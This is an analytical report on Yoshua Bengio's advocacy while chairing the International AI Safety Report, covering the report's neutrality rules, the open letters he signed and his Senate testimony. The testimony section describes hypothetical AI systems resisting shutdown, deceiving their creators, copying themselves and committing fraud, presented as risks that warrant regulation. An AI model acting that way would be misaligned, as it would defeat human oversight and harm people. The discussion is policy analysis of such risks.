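# Yoshua Bengio's public advocacy while chairing the International AI Safety Report

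## The chair's task and the rules for the report

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's AI research institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. Since November 2023 he has chaired the International AI Safety Report (the Report), which gathers the research on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to reduce those risks.

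The Report takes no position on policy, but its Chair, Yoshua Bengio, has taken many. He has signed open letters, supported an AI safety bill in California, founded a nonprofit called LawZero that works on a different kind of AI and, in 2026, urged companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems. Critics have objected to his funders, his alarm about AI and his campaigning, though no formal conflict-of-interest complaint or ruling is known. Whether his advocacy conflicts with his role as Chair depends largely on the job he accepted in 2023 and its terms.

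### The commission from Bletchley

In November 2023 the UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Thirty nations agreed there to build a common body of evidence on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) through an independent international report. The UK, as host, then commissioned Bengio to deliver it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page. Bengio describes the chairmanship on his website as part of an international mandate, which is also accurate, since the mandate came from the thirty governments that agreed to the report.

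The UK government also supplies most of the staff. A Secretariat inside the UK's AI Safety Institute (since 2025 the AI Security Institute) runs the administration, as Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair. The 2026 edition lists nine staff at the UK institute and five at Mila. The Office of the Chair's press release, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, gives one contact address at Mila and one at the British ministry.

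Officials first called the project the State of the Science report. They renamed it on 1 February 2024, the day they presented a 32-member Expert Advisory Panel and a set of guiding principles, and the title changed again, to the present one, in January 2025. Five publications have appeared:

- The interim report came out on 17 May 2024, in time for the AI summit in Seoul. Bengio counts more than 70 contributors, among them the 32 experts whom governments and international bodies had nominated.
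- The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit. In the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the press release for the launch, officials wrote that the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired it.
- Two shorter Key Updates came in October and November 2025, the first on capabilities and what they imply for risk, the second on safeguards and risk management. A yearly report had proved too slow for the field, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.
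- The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, before the summit in India, and the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) put the number of experts involved at over 100.

### The rules of February 2024

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the principles and procedures in 33 numbered clauses. Bengio, as Chair, and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed on these rules, including those that govern his own role. Most of the clauses deal with logistics, and perhaps a dozen concern the Chair.

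Clause 7 comes closest to a rule on conflicts. Under it, reports are to be open about their sources and about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". It does not define an interest, set a threshold in money or time, or provide a form or deadline for declaring one. In practice, readers get a list of affiliations. At the launch of the January 2025 edition, Bengio appeared as a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila; LawZero did not yet exist. By October of that year, the first Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), listed his affiliations as Université de Montréal, LawZero and Mila. The second edition lists the same three.

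On a lenient reading, the Report's contributors page satisfies clause 7, because a post at LawZero is an interest and the page discloses it. On a stricter reading, the disclosure would also need to cover who funds LawZero and what it is trying to build. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has no entry for declarations of interest in its contents list, and no separate published declarations by the Chair or the writers have been found. The European Commission, by contrast, publishes biographies and declarations of interest for the members of its own scientific panel on AI.

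Under clause 8, reports should state clearly where experts agree and acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". Clauses 5 and 6 also call for a range of views among the contributors and an impartial weighing of the evidence. Researchers disagree sharply over loss of control, the scenario in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, and Bengio is one of the best-known voices on one side. Clause 8 therefore obliges him to oversee a fair account of views opposed to his own, which is a heavier duty than it would be for a chair without known opinions.

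Contributors to the 2026 report disagreed about the dangers of AI. Sayash Kapoor was in the Writing Group and Arvind Narayanan was a Senior Adviser. Both are Princeton computer scientists who argue that AI is a normal technology and that much of the talk of catastrophe is misplaced. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share Bengio's alarm, were also Senior Advisers.

Clause 11 is the neutrality rule: "Reports will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations." It uses "will", where clauses 7 and 8 use "should". It is much easier to check a report for recommendations than for neutrality, because a report that recommends nothing could still favor one side through which risks it describes at length and which studies it relies on. The clause applies to the reports and does not mention the people who make them.

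Later wording differs slightly from clause 11. The second edition states that it makes no "specific" policy recommendations, an adjective that clause 11 lacks, but its front matter adds that neither the Report nor the Panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. The second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) had already included that broader statement. The one adjective is too little evidence to infer a change of policy.

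The Chair's powers are in clauses 16 and 17. He has "ultimate responsibility" for a report and oversees it from beginning to end. The Panel advises him, and he has the final decision on three matters:

- the scope of the report;
- the composition of the Writing Group;
- the content, down to the wording of the final version.

The Chair also appoints the senior advisers (clause 19) and chairs the meetings at which the Panel comments on his drafts (clause 24). The Secretariat may advise him on the choice of writers, but the decision is his under clause 27.

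The power over scope is the easiest of these to overlook. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. In his foreword, Bengio attributes the change to extensive consultation and a wish to complement the work of the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI. There is no sign that he imposed it. Still, the ban on recommendations in clause 11 does not cover decisions about scope, even though they determine which dangers a minister will read about in the Report.

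Three clauses on disputes check the Chair's authority. The Chair and Secretariat first try to bring the Panel to consensus (clause 31). If that fails, the Chair makes "a final decision on substance of the differing views" (clause 32). Panel members then see a near-final version, and those who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix (clause 33). A dissenter can therefore record an objection but cannot block a sentence. The rules give no equivalent right to a Writing Group member who thinks the Chair has slanted a chapter, short of resigning or going public. The procedure also covers only disagreements about content, so a Panel member could not use it to complain about the Chair's conduct outside the Report.

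### What the rules leave out

The 33 clauses do not cover what the Chair may say or sign outside the Report. They contain no procedure for recusing him from passages that touch his own interests, and they name no person or committee to judge whether he has a conflict. The closest they come to oversight is clause 29, under which the Secretariat is to meet him regularly and "advise the Chair in all their duties". They also do not specify how long a Chair serves or how one could be removed. The UK government said in its press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* that the principles took inspiration from the IPCC, among others, but they include no counterpart to the IPCC's written conflict-of-interest policy.

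Bengio breaks no clause of the 2024 rules when he signs an open letter or endorses a bill. A critic who thinks this advocacy conflicts with his role as chair therefore has to appeal to a general standard of conduct or argue that the rules should have been stricter. Clause 7 does cover interests, though loosely.

Part of the text may also have lapsed. Clause 15 limits "the below" to the first two publications of the first report, which were the interim report and the January 2025 edition. Read strictly, everything from clause 16 on, including the Chair's final say and the Panel's right to a dissenting footnote, expired in January 2025. The principles, which include transparency and policy neutrality, come before clause 15 and have no expiry date, but under clause 14 the principles and procedures should be "reviewed and updated ahead of publication of further reports".

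There is little public evidence of whether anyone carried out that review. The rules are on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, whose update log shows only one change between February 2024 and July 2025, a new list of Panel members. The Report has since moved to its own website, and no revised version of the rules has been found. That is weak evidence that none exists, since the Chair and the Panel could have agreed changes without announcing them. But clause 3 requires a process that is "open and publicly known", and an unpublished revision would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

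The 2026 edition at least suggests that the old arrangement continued by custom. Its disclaimer gives the Chair ultimate responsibility in nearly the words of clause 16, but two phrases differ from the 2024 text. The Panel now provides "technical feedback only", whereas under clause 22 it advised on content. The writing team, led by the Chair, "jointly had full discretion" over the Report's content, whereas clause 17 gave the Chair the final say. An outsider cannot tell whether the second change reflects a real sharing of power or only a more collegial description of the same arrangement.

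### Conflict of interest and some neighbouring terms

People object to Bengio's double role for different reasons, and the 2024 rules provide no terms for distinguishing those reasons.

A **conflict of interest** is a financial, professional or personal stake that could impair someone's judgement in an official task or give someone an unfair advantage. For example, a member of a drug-approval panel who owns shares in the drug's manufacturer has a conflict of interest, regardless of how she votes or whether she is honest.

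A **prior commitment** is a firmly held and publicly stated view on the question under assessment, whether or not the holder stands to gain from it. A doctor who has campaigned for years for a sugar tax, and then joins a panel reviewing the evidence on sugar and heart disease, has a prior commitment. Science academies usually call this "bias". The IAP, a worldwide network of such academies, treats it separately from conflict of interest in its policy. It declined to adopt rigid standards for either, because the most competent people in a field tend to hold many posts, some of which outsiders can easily take for conflicts, and because a panel may need one strong view to balance another.

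That reasoning fits a panel better than a chair. Fifteen members with strong opinions can offset one another, but Clause 17 gives the final decision to the chair alone, and nobody of equal rank can offset his views. However, the Report has many writers and reviewers who would notice a slanted draft, and some of them have their own public platforms.

The **appearance of a conflict** arises when a reasonable outsider would suspect that a stake is influencing someone's judgement, even if it is not. Suppose a judge's brother used to work for one of the parties. The judge may be unaffected, but the losing side cannot know that. Some organisations require disclosure on this ground alone. ICARS, an international centre that works on antimicrobial resistance, has its board members disclose any "actual, perceived or potential" conflict, update the form at least once a year and reconsider it before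 each meeting. The IAP warns in its policy that an allegation of conflict can undermine the report of a fully competent panel.

A chair acts in a **personal capacity** when speaking or signing as an individual, not for the body they chair. CBS News' November 2026 interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, is a clear example. Its introduction identifies him by his university post and LawZero, does not mention the Report, and describes his wish for companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable AI. By contrast, in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the second edition, he spoke as Chair about the Report's findings.

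The second edition also separates the Report from Bengio's own views, with a disclaimer that it "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair". It is less clear how well audiences keep the two apart. LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio* page lists the chairmanship among his posts. In October 2025, Bengio (2025) used the same social media account to announce the first Key Update and to promote a public statement on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). A follower would have seen both under the same name and photograph, and might well have failed to distinguish his advocacy from the Report's work.

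### The Report and the outside acts, by date

Bengio was already campaigning before he became chair. He had signed two prominent open letters on AI risk and testified to the US Senate before the Bletchley summit, so the British government knew of this commitment when it appointed him. LawZero, the most obvious candidate for a conflicting interest, launched after the first full edition was published.

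Some of Bengio's outside advocacy came very close to the Report's publication dates. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, appeared five days after the first edition and counted the Report among the summits' early achievements. His outside advocacy became more frequent from the summer of 2026, with several acts in official or semi-official settings. He co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, whose first report is dated 1 July (L'Express, *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA*). He sat on the steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). In September he gave the news agency AFP an interview, which The Korea Times ran as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A week later he told the Security Council that it faced an unprecedented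 threat (Bengio, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

| Date | The Report | Bengio's outside acts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *Before his appointment* | Signs an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
| May 2023 | *Before his appointment* | Signs a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| July 2023 | *Before his appointment* | Testifies to a US Senate subcommittee |
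| November 2023 | Bletchley summit; Bengio becomes Chair | |
| 1 February 2024 | Principles and procedures; first Panel | |
| 17 May 2024 | Interim report | |
| August 2024 | | Writes in support of California's SB 1047 |
| Autumn 2024 to July 2025 | | Chairs a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| 29 January 2025 | First edition | |
| 3 February 2025 | | Co-writes the paper on the future of the AI summits |
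| June 2025 | | Launches LawZero |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | Signs and promotes the superintelligence statement |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update | |
| 3 February 2026 | Second edition | |
| 1 July 2026 | | First report of the UN panel, which he co-chairs |
| August 2026 | | Singapore Consensus, as a member of the steering committee |
| 16 September 2026 | | AFP interview on "losing control" of AI |
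| 23 September 2026 | | Speech to the UN Security Council |
| November 2026 | | Interview with CBS News urging a stop to ever more capable AI |

When the first edition came out, the British government confirmed Bengio as Chair only for 2025, but he also chaired the February 2026 edition. A World Economic Forum profile that mentions his UN post, and so dates from that month or later, still gives him the title. No announcement of a successor or a third edition has come to light. All three main publications have come out shortly before an AI summit, and the next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). If the pattern holds, a third edition would need writers soon, and someone would have to decide whether Bengio picks them.

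## Open letters and joint statements, 2023 to 2025

Between March 2023 and October 2025, Bengio signed or endorsed at least ten joint texts on the dangers of AI, not counting a letter backing California's SB 1047. Four predate his appointment as Chair. He supported the others while he had the final say on how the Report described the same dangers.

### Before the appointment

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, organised the first letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. It also urged governments and developers to set up new regulators, track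 large pools of computing power, watermark AI output and establish liability for harm caused by AI.

Future of Life Institute staff listed Bengio first among the prominent signatories in the PDF of the letter, as founder and scientific director of Mila, Turing laureate and professor. He then joined the institute's representatives at an online press conference, where he urged society to slow down and conceded that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). In an article quoted in Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that the unexpected speed of progress had changed his mind.

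The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023), is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It addresses no one in particular and proposes no measures. Perhaps for that reason, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it alongside Bengio, who had asked them two months earlier to stop training their next models. The Center, a nonprofit in San Francisco, listed him second, after Hinton, with his university and Mila as affiliations. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also named Hinton and Bengio, both Turing laureates, before any of the executives.

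Two more texts came out shortly before the Bletchley summit. Bengio, Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and about twenty others released a short paper with a policy supplement. Common Dreams reported that they urged humanity to deal with present harms and prepare for new ones. A paper with a similar title, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, followed in *Science* in May 2024, the same month as the Report's interim edition. On 31 October 2023, Bengio was one of four conveners of the first *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The participants called in general terms for coordinated research and governance.

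### How the letters gathered names

In late May 2023 Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, opened an email from Max Tegmark, FLI's president, asking him to sign the extinction statement. The subject line was "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei" (Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic). *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023), an investigation for the Canadian news site The Logic, begins with this email.

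Brena had signed the pause letter two months earlier, mainly because he worried about job losses and companies taking people's data without consent. He turned down the second invitation because he thought the idea of AI wiping out humanity had little basis in science, and he found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after COVID-19.

The email shows FLI recruiting for a statement that another organisation had written. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, confirmed to Brownell that the institute had contacted people in its network and said the two organisations shared a goal. Brownell does not report whether Bengio knew about the subject line or approved it, so the email is weak evidence about his own conduct, although it indicates how much FLI valued his name.

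Richard Sutton, a Canadian AI pioneer whom journalists often group with Bengio and Hinton, told Brownell that Bengio had approached him about signing the pause letter. Sutton refused to sign. He regarded the letters as a deliberate effort to shift the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable, and was "extremely disappointed" in both Bengio and Hinton.

This is one man's recollection, but it fits what Bengio told Brownell in an emailed statement. Bengio defended signing and promoting such letters as essential to protecting democracy and humanity. He added that he had no affiliation with FLI or the Center for AI Safety and did not consider himself an effective altruist. Donors from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, had supported both groups.

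The post of Chair did not exist in the spring of 2023, so neither Tegmark nor Bengio could have used the title then. At the Bletchley summit later that year, François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, cited Bengio's appointment as an example of Canada's "thought leadership" on AI. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, told Brownell for an article published on 27 November that letters signed by scientists such as Bengio and Hinton had played a huge role in changing the conversation.

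### Signing as Chair

At the IDAIS meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, less than six weeks after the UK government published the neutrality rule, Bengio and other scientists recommended "red lines" that AI development should never cross. They wanted to ban systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, and systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. On the second day, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The interim report came out about two months later.

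The next letter was much narrower. On 4 June 2024, eighteen days after the interim report, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, nearly all from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). It argued that staff should be free to take their concerns about risks to the public until there is an adequate process for raising them. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) treated it as a plea to the industry for openness. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter but were not signatories, and their names appear without affiliations.

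In September 2024, at the third IDAIS meeting in Venice, Bengio and his colleagues asked governments for emergency agreements on AI, a system of safety guarantees and more research funding. Their statement, printed in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would also require companies to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. That same month, Bengio and the social scientist Alondra Nelson co-sponsored the Manhattan Declaration, an appeal on global AI governance. The signatory list published by Mila includes three of his posts but not his chairmanship of the International AI Safety Report.

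It is hard to establish how prominently the IDAIS organisers used his title as Chair in 2024. Their website now lists him as Chair of the "International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI", a name the Report dropped in January 2025. The same entry lists him as Mila's scientific advisor, although he was still its scientific director when the first edition came out, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). Someone has clearly updated part of the entry since he signed, so it cannot show how he was listed at the time. Fortune (2024), covering the Venice statement, introduced him as a Turing Award winner.

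Bengio may also have signed a fourth IDAIS statement, from Shanghai in July 2025. A copy of the group's website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists him as a signatory, again as Chair. The main site credits him only with the first three statements, but its credits are unreliable for Shanghai because they also omit Hinton, who was there.

#### The call for red lines

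The Global Call for AI Red Lines of 22 September 2025 took the Beijing idea to the United Nations. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Russell's research centre at Berkeley organised it, and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace laureate, announced it during the General Assembly's anniversary session. The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust means of enforcement. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but says that the campaign endorses no particular line.

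*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), a press release from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, describes Bengio as a "2018 Turing Award Laureate" and includes a comment in which he calls red lines a crucial step towards preventing unacceptable risks. His longer entry on the campaign's website includes the chairmanship under its old name, as well as LawZero and Mila. It has no note that he signed in a personal capacity.

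Sören Mindermann's entry on that list is more awkward for the Report than Bengio's. A reader could discount one title among Bengio's many, but Mindermann signed only as "Scientific Lead, International AI Safety Report", and the Report takes no position on policy. These titles come from a July 2026 copy of the list and may differ from those at the launch.

The organisers planned to present the call at AI Safety Connect, an event at UN headquarters, three days after the launch. Bengio gave a keynote there on the hazards of AI agents, according to Communications of the ACM. The Report's first Key Update followed in October.

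#### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute released the roughly thirty-word *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. It does not specify who should impose the ban, though only governments could.

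Bengio's comment beside his signature is milder than the text he signed and does not include the word "prohibition". According to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, he wrote that scientists must work out how to design AI systems that are incapable of harming people, and that the public needs a stronger say. Many people from LawZero and Mila also signed.

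The signatories disagreed about what they had asked for. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's press release, quotes Tegmark as claiming that experts want to ban superintelligence, and Russell as denying that this is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". FLI's website dates the release to March 2026, although it describes the launch of October 2025. On Russell's reading, the signatories want only adequate safety measures for a dangerous technology. The statement supports Tegmark better, since it calls for a "prohibition", but Russell is right that the prohibition could be lifted. The release describes Bengio as the world's most cited AI scientist and a professor in Montreal, and does not mention that he chairs the International AI Safety Report.

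### From a warning to a ban

The table orders the main texts by how close each is to a pure statement about risk, with the closest first. The order of some of the middle rows is debatable.

| Text | Demand | Addressee | Chair's title beside his name | Nearest publication of the Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | None | Not yet Chair | None yet |
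| Right to warn, June 2024 | Let employees report risks | AI companies | No | Interim report, 18 days earlier |
| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees, research money | Governments and developers | On the website, date unclear | Interim report, almost four months earlier |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | International agreement by the end of 2026, content open | Governments | On the website, not in the press release | First Key Update, the following month |
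| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Bans on systems with listed abilities | Governments and developers | On the website, date unclear | Interim report, two months later |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month halt to training above GPT-4 | AI companies, then governments | Not yet Chair | None yet |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition until two conditions hold | None named | Not in the press release | First Key Update, the same month |

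Bengio signed the pause letter, which made a detailed demand, before he signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement acknowledging the risk of extinction. He also joined the Beijing call for bans well before he signed the 2025 superintelligence statement. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* presents the 2025 statement as building on the 2023 one. That is fair as a history of the two campaigns, but Bengio's own record did not move steadily from warnings to bans. He made further joint appeals in 2026.

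The superintelligence statement shifts the burden of proof onto developers. Under the pause letter, companies would have resumed training after six months unless someone extended the halt. The later statement has no end date, and companies could not begin developing superintelligence until scientists and the public were satisfied.

These differences matter because of Clause 11 of the Report's rules. A government that opposes a treaty or a ban is supposed to be able to use the Report anyway, because the Report contains evidence and leaves the decision to its readers. Under this rule, the Report could discuss at length whether AI might cause human extinction, and how far experts disagree, but it could not present the red lines call or the superintelligence statement as a conclusion. When the Chair signs either one in his own name, he takes a side on a question that the Report must leave open,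 and officials on the other side have a reason to read his work more warily.

Even the mild texts could raise concerns about bias in the Report, because a statement about extinction addresses a risk that the Report assesses. If Bengio's convictions were to slant a chapter, it would be through his view of how likely a catastrophe is, which he expressed in the extinction statement as much as in any call for a ban. His policy demands mostly affect how outsiders see the Report, rather than its content.

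The superintelligence statement raises both worries because the ban would end only with a "broad scientific consensus" on safety. The signatories did not say who would decide whether this consensus existed, and they did not mention the Report. But a government wanting to know where scientists agree on AI safety would very likely consult the Report. Bengio has thus endorsed a policy whose duration could depend partly on a document over which he has the final say. The statement therefore ties his advocacy to his official work more closely than any other letter does, though this link is inferred from the wording and would matter only if governments adopted the ban.

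The timing of the letters is weaker evidence. Two of them appeared within weeks of the first Key Update, and the right-to-warn letter came soon after the interim report, so journalists and officials may well have encountered Bengio in both roles in the same month. There is no sign that anyone planned this. The General Assembly's calendar explains the date of the red lines call, and employees of AI companies wrote the right-to-warn letter. Key Updates came out in both October and November 2025, so almost any letter that autumn would have appeared close to one.

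### The arguments for and against signing

Bengio set out his reasons for speaking up in an essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which he posted in mid-2024, about seven months into the chairmanship. He argues that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI system behave as its developers intend, and that nobody can rule out such a system arriving within years, while laws and treaties can take decades. He also argues that the probability of disaster is too high to ignore, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. If all this is right, a scientist who waits for certainty before warning the public will probably do so too late.

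Some people had asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because, by his account, they worried it would draw attention away from the damage AI already does to human rights. He replied that nobody tells campaigners to keep quiet about climate change for the sake of the debate on child labour. He wrote that he would see the point of silence if his critics had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible. He also thought the two camps should be allies, since both want governments to step in, and he urged everyone who wants "regulation with effective teeth" to unite.

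This is a good argument for a scientist to speak, but it is less clearly an argument for the Chair to do so, since Hinton, Russell and many others were giving the same warnings without holding his post. Bengio could answer that the neutrality rule prevents him from calling for new laws in the Report. He must therefore either do so elsewhere or keep his view to himself while he is Chair, and the governments that wanted a neutral report did not ask him to keep silent.

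Critics of the letters objected to the influence of famous scientists' prestige. Sutton said that Bengio and Hinton were giving credence to a campaign of fear without offering "any worthwhile arguments", and Brownell found others in Canadian AI who disliked the credibility the two men had given it. None of the critics in Brownell's article objected to the chair of an official assessment signing letters.

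Their complaint can be extended to Bengio's position as Chair of the Report. Readers might trust a letter more because the Chair signed it, in which case the campaign benefits from the authority of thirty governments that never endorsed the campaign. There is little evidence for this. In their press releases, the organisers of the two big campaigns of 2025 relied on his Turing Award and citation count. The title of Chair appears mainly in long lists of signatories, where omitting it would have made almost no difference to the campaigns.

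A reader might also trust the Report less because its Chair has called for a ban. This seems to me the more serious problem, and leaving out his title does little to solve it, because officials who follow AI policy already know he chairs the Report.

Bengio has also used the Report's authority in his own arguments. Early in his 2024 essay he mentions that he chairs the Report, and he then refers readers to it about half a dozen times, usually for evidence that the dangers are real. At one point he recommends it for its range of expert views on loss of control, including some that differ from his own.

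## Testimony to the US Senate

Bengio's evidence to the US Senate is in his own words and far more detailed than a joint letter, but most of it predates his time as Chair. He testified to the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law on 25 July 2023, more than three months before the Bletchley summit. After his appointment, he gave senators one further statement, in December 2023. No later evidence to Congress is known.

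### How AI could cause large-scale harm

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July hearing, wanted it to lay the groundwork for legislation. The other witnesses were Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei. Bengio submitted a detailed *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), which begins with how soon AI might match human abilities. He had once expected this to take a few decades to a century, but now thought it might take between a few years and a couple of decades. The possibility that it could take five years troubled him most, because scientists and regulators would probably need longer than that to prepare.

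Bengio's argument depends on the distinction between a system's goals and its ability to achieve them. Developers can improve the ability without improving the goals, and a user can replace a harmless goal with a harmful one by changing the instructions. Even a well-meaning developer cannot specify a goal completely. Bengio compared this to a contract, which can never cover every circumstance, so one party can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. He told the senators that nobody had solved the alignment problem, the task of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

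He then described three ways AI could cause major harm. In the first, someone uses AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen or a computer virus, with much less expertise than this used to require. In the second, a system harms people by accident. Bengio's examples ranged from loan software that discriminates against people of colour to a human operator following a military system's bad advice during a nuclear alert. The third is loss of control. A system with almost any goal may have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off, and this puts it in conflict with anyone who tries to switch it off. Developers usually close loopholes only after something has gone wrong, and he argued that with a superhuman system they might get only a few chances to do so.

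Bengio also addressed the common objection that a piece of code cannot hurt anyone in the physical world. He asked senators to imagine a superhuman system with internet access and a bank account, and asked whether anyone could guarantee that it would not copy itself to other computers, make money through fraud, pay people to do things for it or recruit criminals. This argument shows that such behaviour is hard to rule out if one assumes superhuman ability, not that a system would behave this way. He based that premise on the recent pace of progress and the advantages of digital hardware, such as easy copying. The first two scenarios depend on it much less, because he could point to existing systems. He acknowledged "a lot of uncertainty" about the most extreme risks and said that he leaned towards prudence because the stakes were so high.

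### What he asked Congress to do

Bengio identified four places governments could intervene: who has access to powerful AI, how well its goals match human intentions, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. His three main proposals were national and international regulation, a large increase in research on AI safety, and work on defences against AI systems that escape control or that criminals use. The regulation would include independent audits and criminal penalties for developing or deploying systems with dangerous abilities. He wanted governments to scrutinise AI more than they do medicines, transport or nuclear power.

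He added twelve more specific measures, which fall roughly into four groups:

- Developers would set up ethics review boards in universities and companies, and document their work and safety analysis before training, before release and afterwards.
- Governments would license the companies and people with access to highly capable systems, register systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power, keep track of training datasets, and restrict the most advanced code and models to licence holders. Many of those licence holders would have to serve the public good.
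- Regulators would impose strict requirements or bans on advanced systems prone to developing goals of their own, until there was clear evidence of safety. They would also require screening of dangerous requests and limits on what capable systems can do online.
- To protect the public, there would be labels on AI-generated content, social media and email accounts tied to people who had shown identification in person, and controls on biotechnology companies' sensitive data and genetically modified organisms.

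Finally, he called for a worldwide treaty and a UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Bengio goes further in some of his answers. When Blumenthal asked for fixes to election disinformation, Bengio suggested that companies stop releasing large pretrained models that anyone can cheaply adapt. He wanted the penalties for "counterfeiting humans" to be at least as high as those for counterfeiting money, and he wanted the world to spend as much on safety as on making AI more capable. He preferred that nonprofit organisations in several allied countries do the research on defences, partly in case one of the governments stopped being democratic. He thought the basic safety rules would need China's agreement too.

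Bengio estimated that the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He said the figure came from his own calculations but did not explain them in his answer or include them in his written testimony, so it is best read as a strong hunch.

Another answer bears more directly on his later job. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked why researchers should have access to social media companies' data. Bengio replied that many academics have no commercial ties and have a reputation to protect, so they make a good yardstick even though "they're not perfect". This is a modest standard of independence, since it allows researchers to hold views on policy.

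### The statement he made as Chair

On 6 December 2023, about five weeks after the Bletchley summit, Bengio gave evidence to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings between senators and outside experts. The session covered risk, alignment and "guarding against doomsday scenarios". *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) is shorter than his July testimony and focuses on the most powerful systems.

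Its main recommendation is that developers of potentially catastrophic AI should have to demonstrate its safety before they fully train or deploy it. Bengio compared this to the rules for new drugs, which require the manufacturer to prove that a product is safe. He argued that companies would have less reason to invest in safety research if the government had to find the faults. The government would also be able to halt a project, and the regulator would hold a one-way off-switch. Russell had asked for a kill switch at the July hearing, but Bengio had not asked for one in his written testimony.

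| Subject | July 2023 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Ban powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe" | Developers demonstrate safety before full training and deployment |
| Power to stop a system | Restrictions and bans, backed by criminal law | Government power to halt a project, and an off-switch for the regulator |
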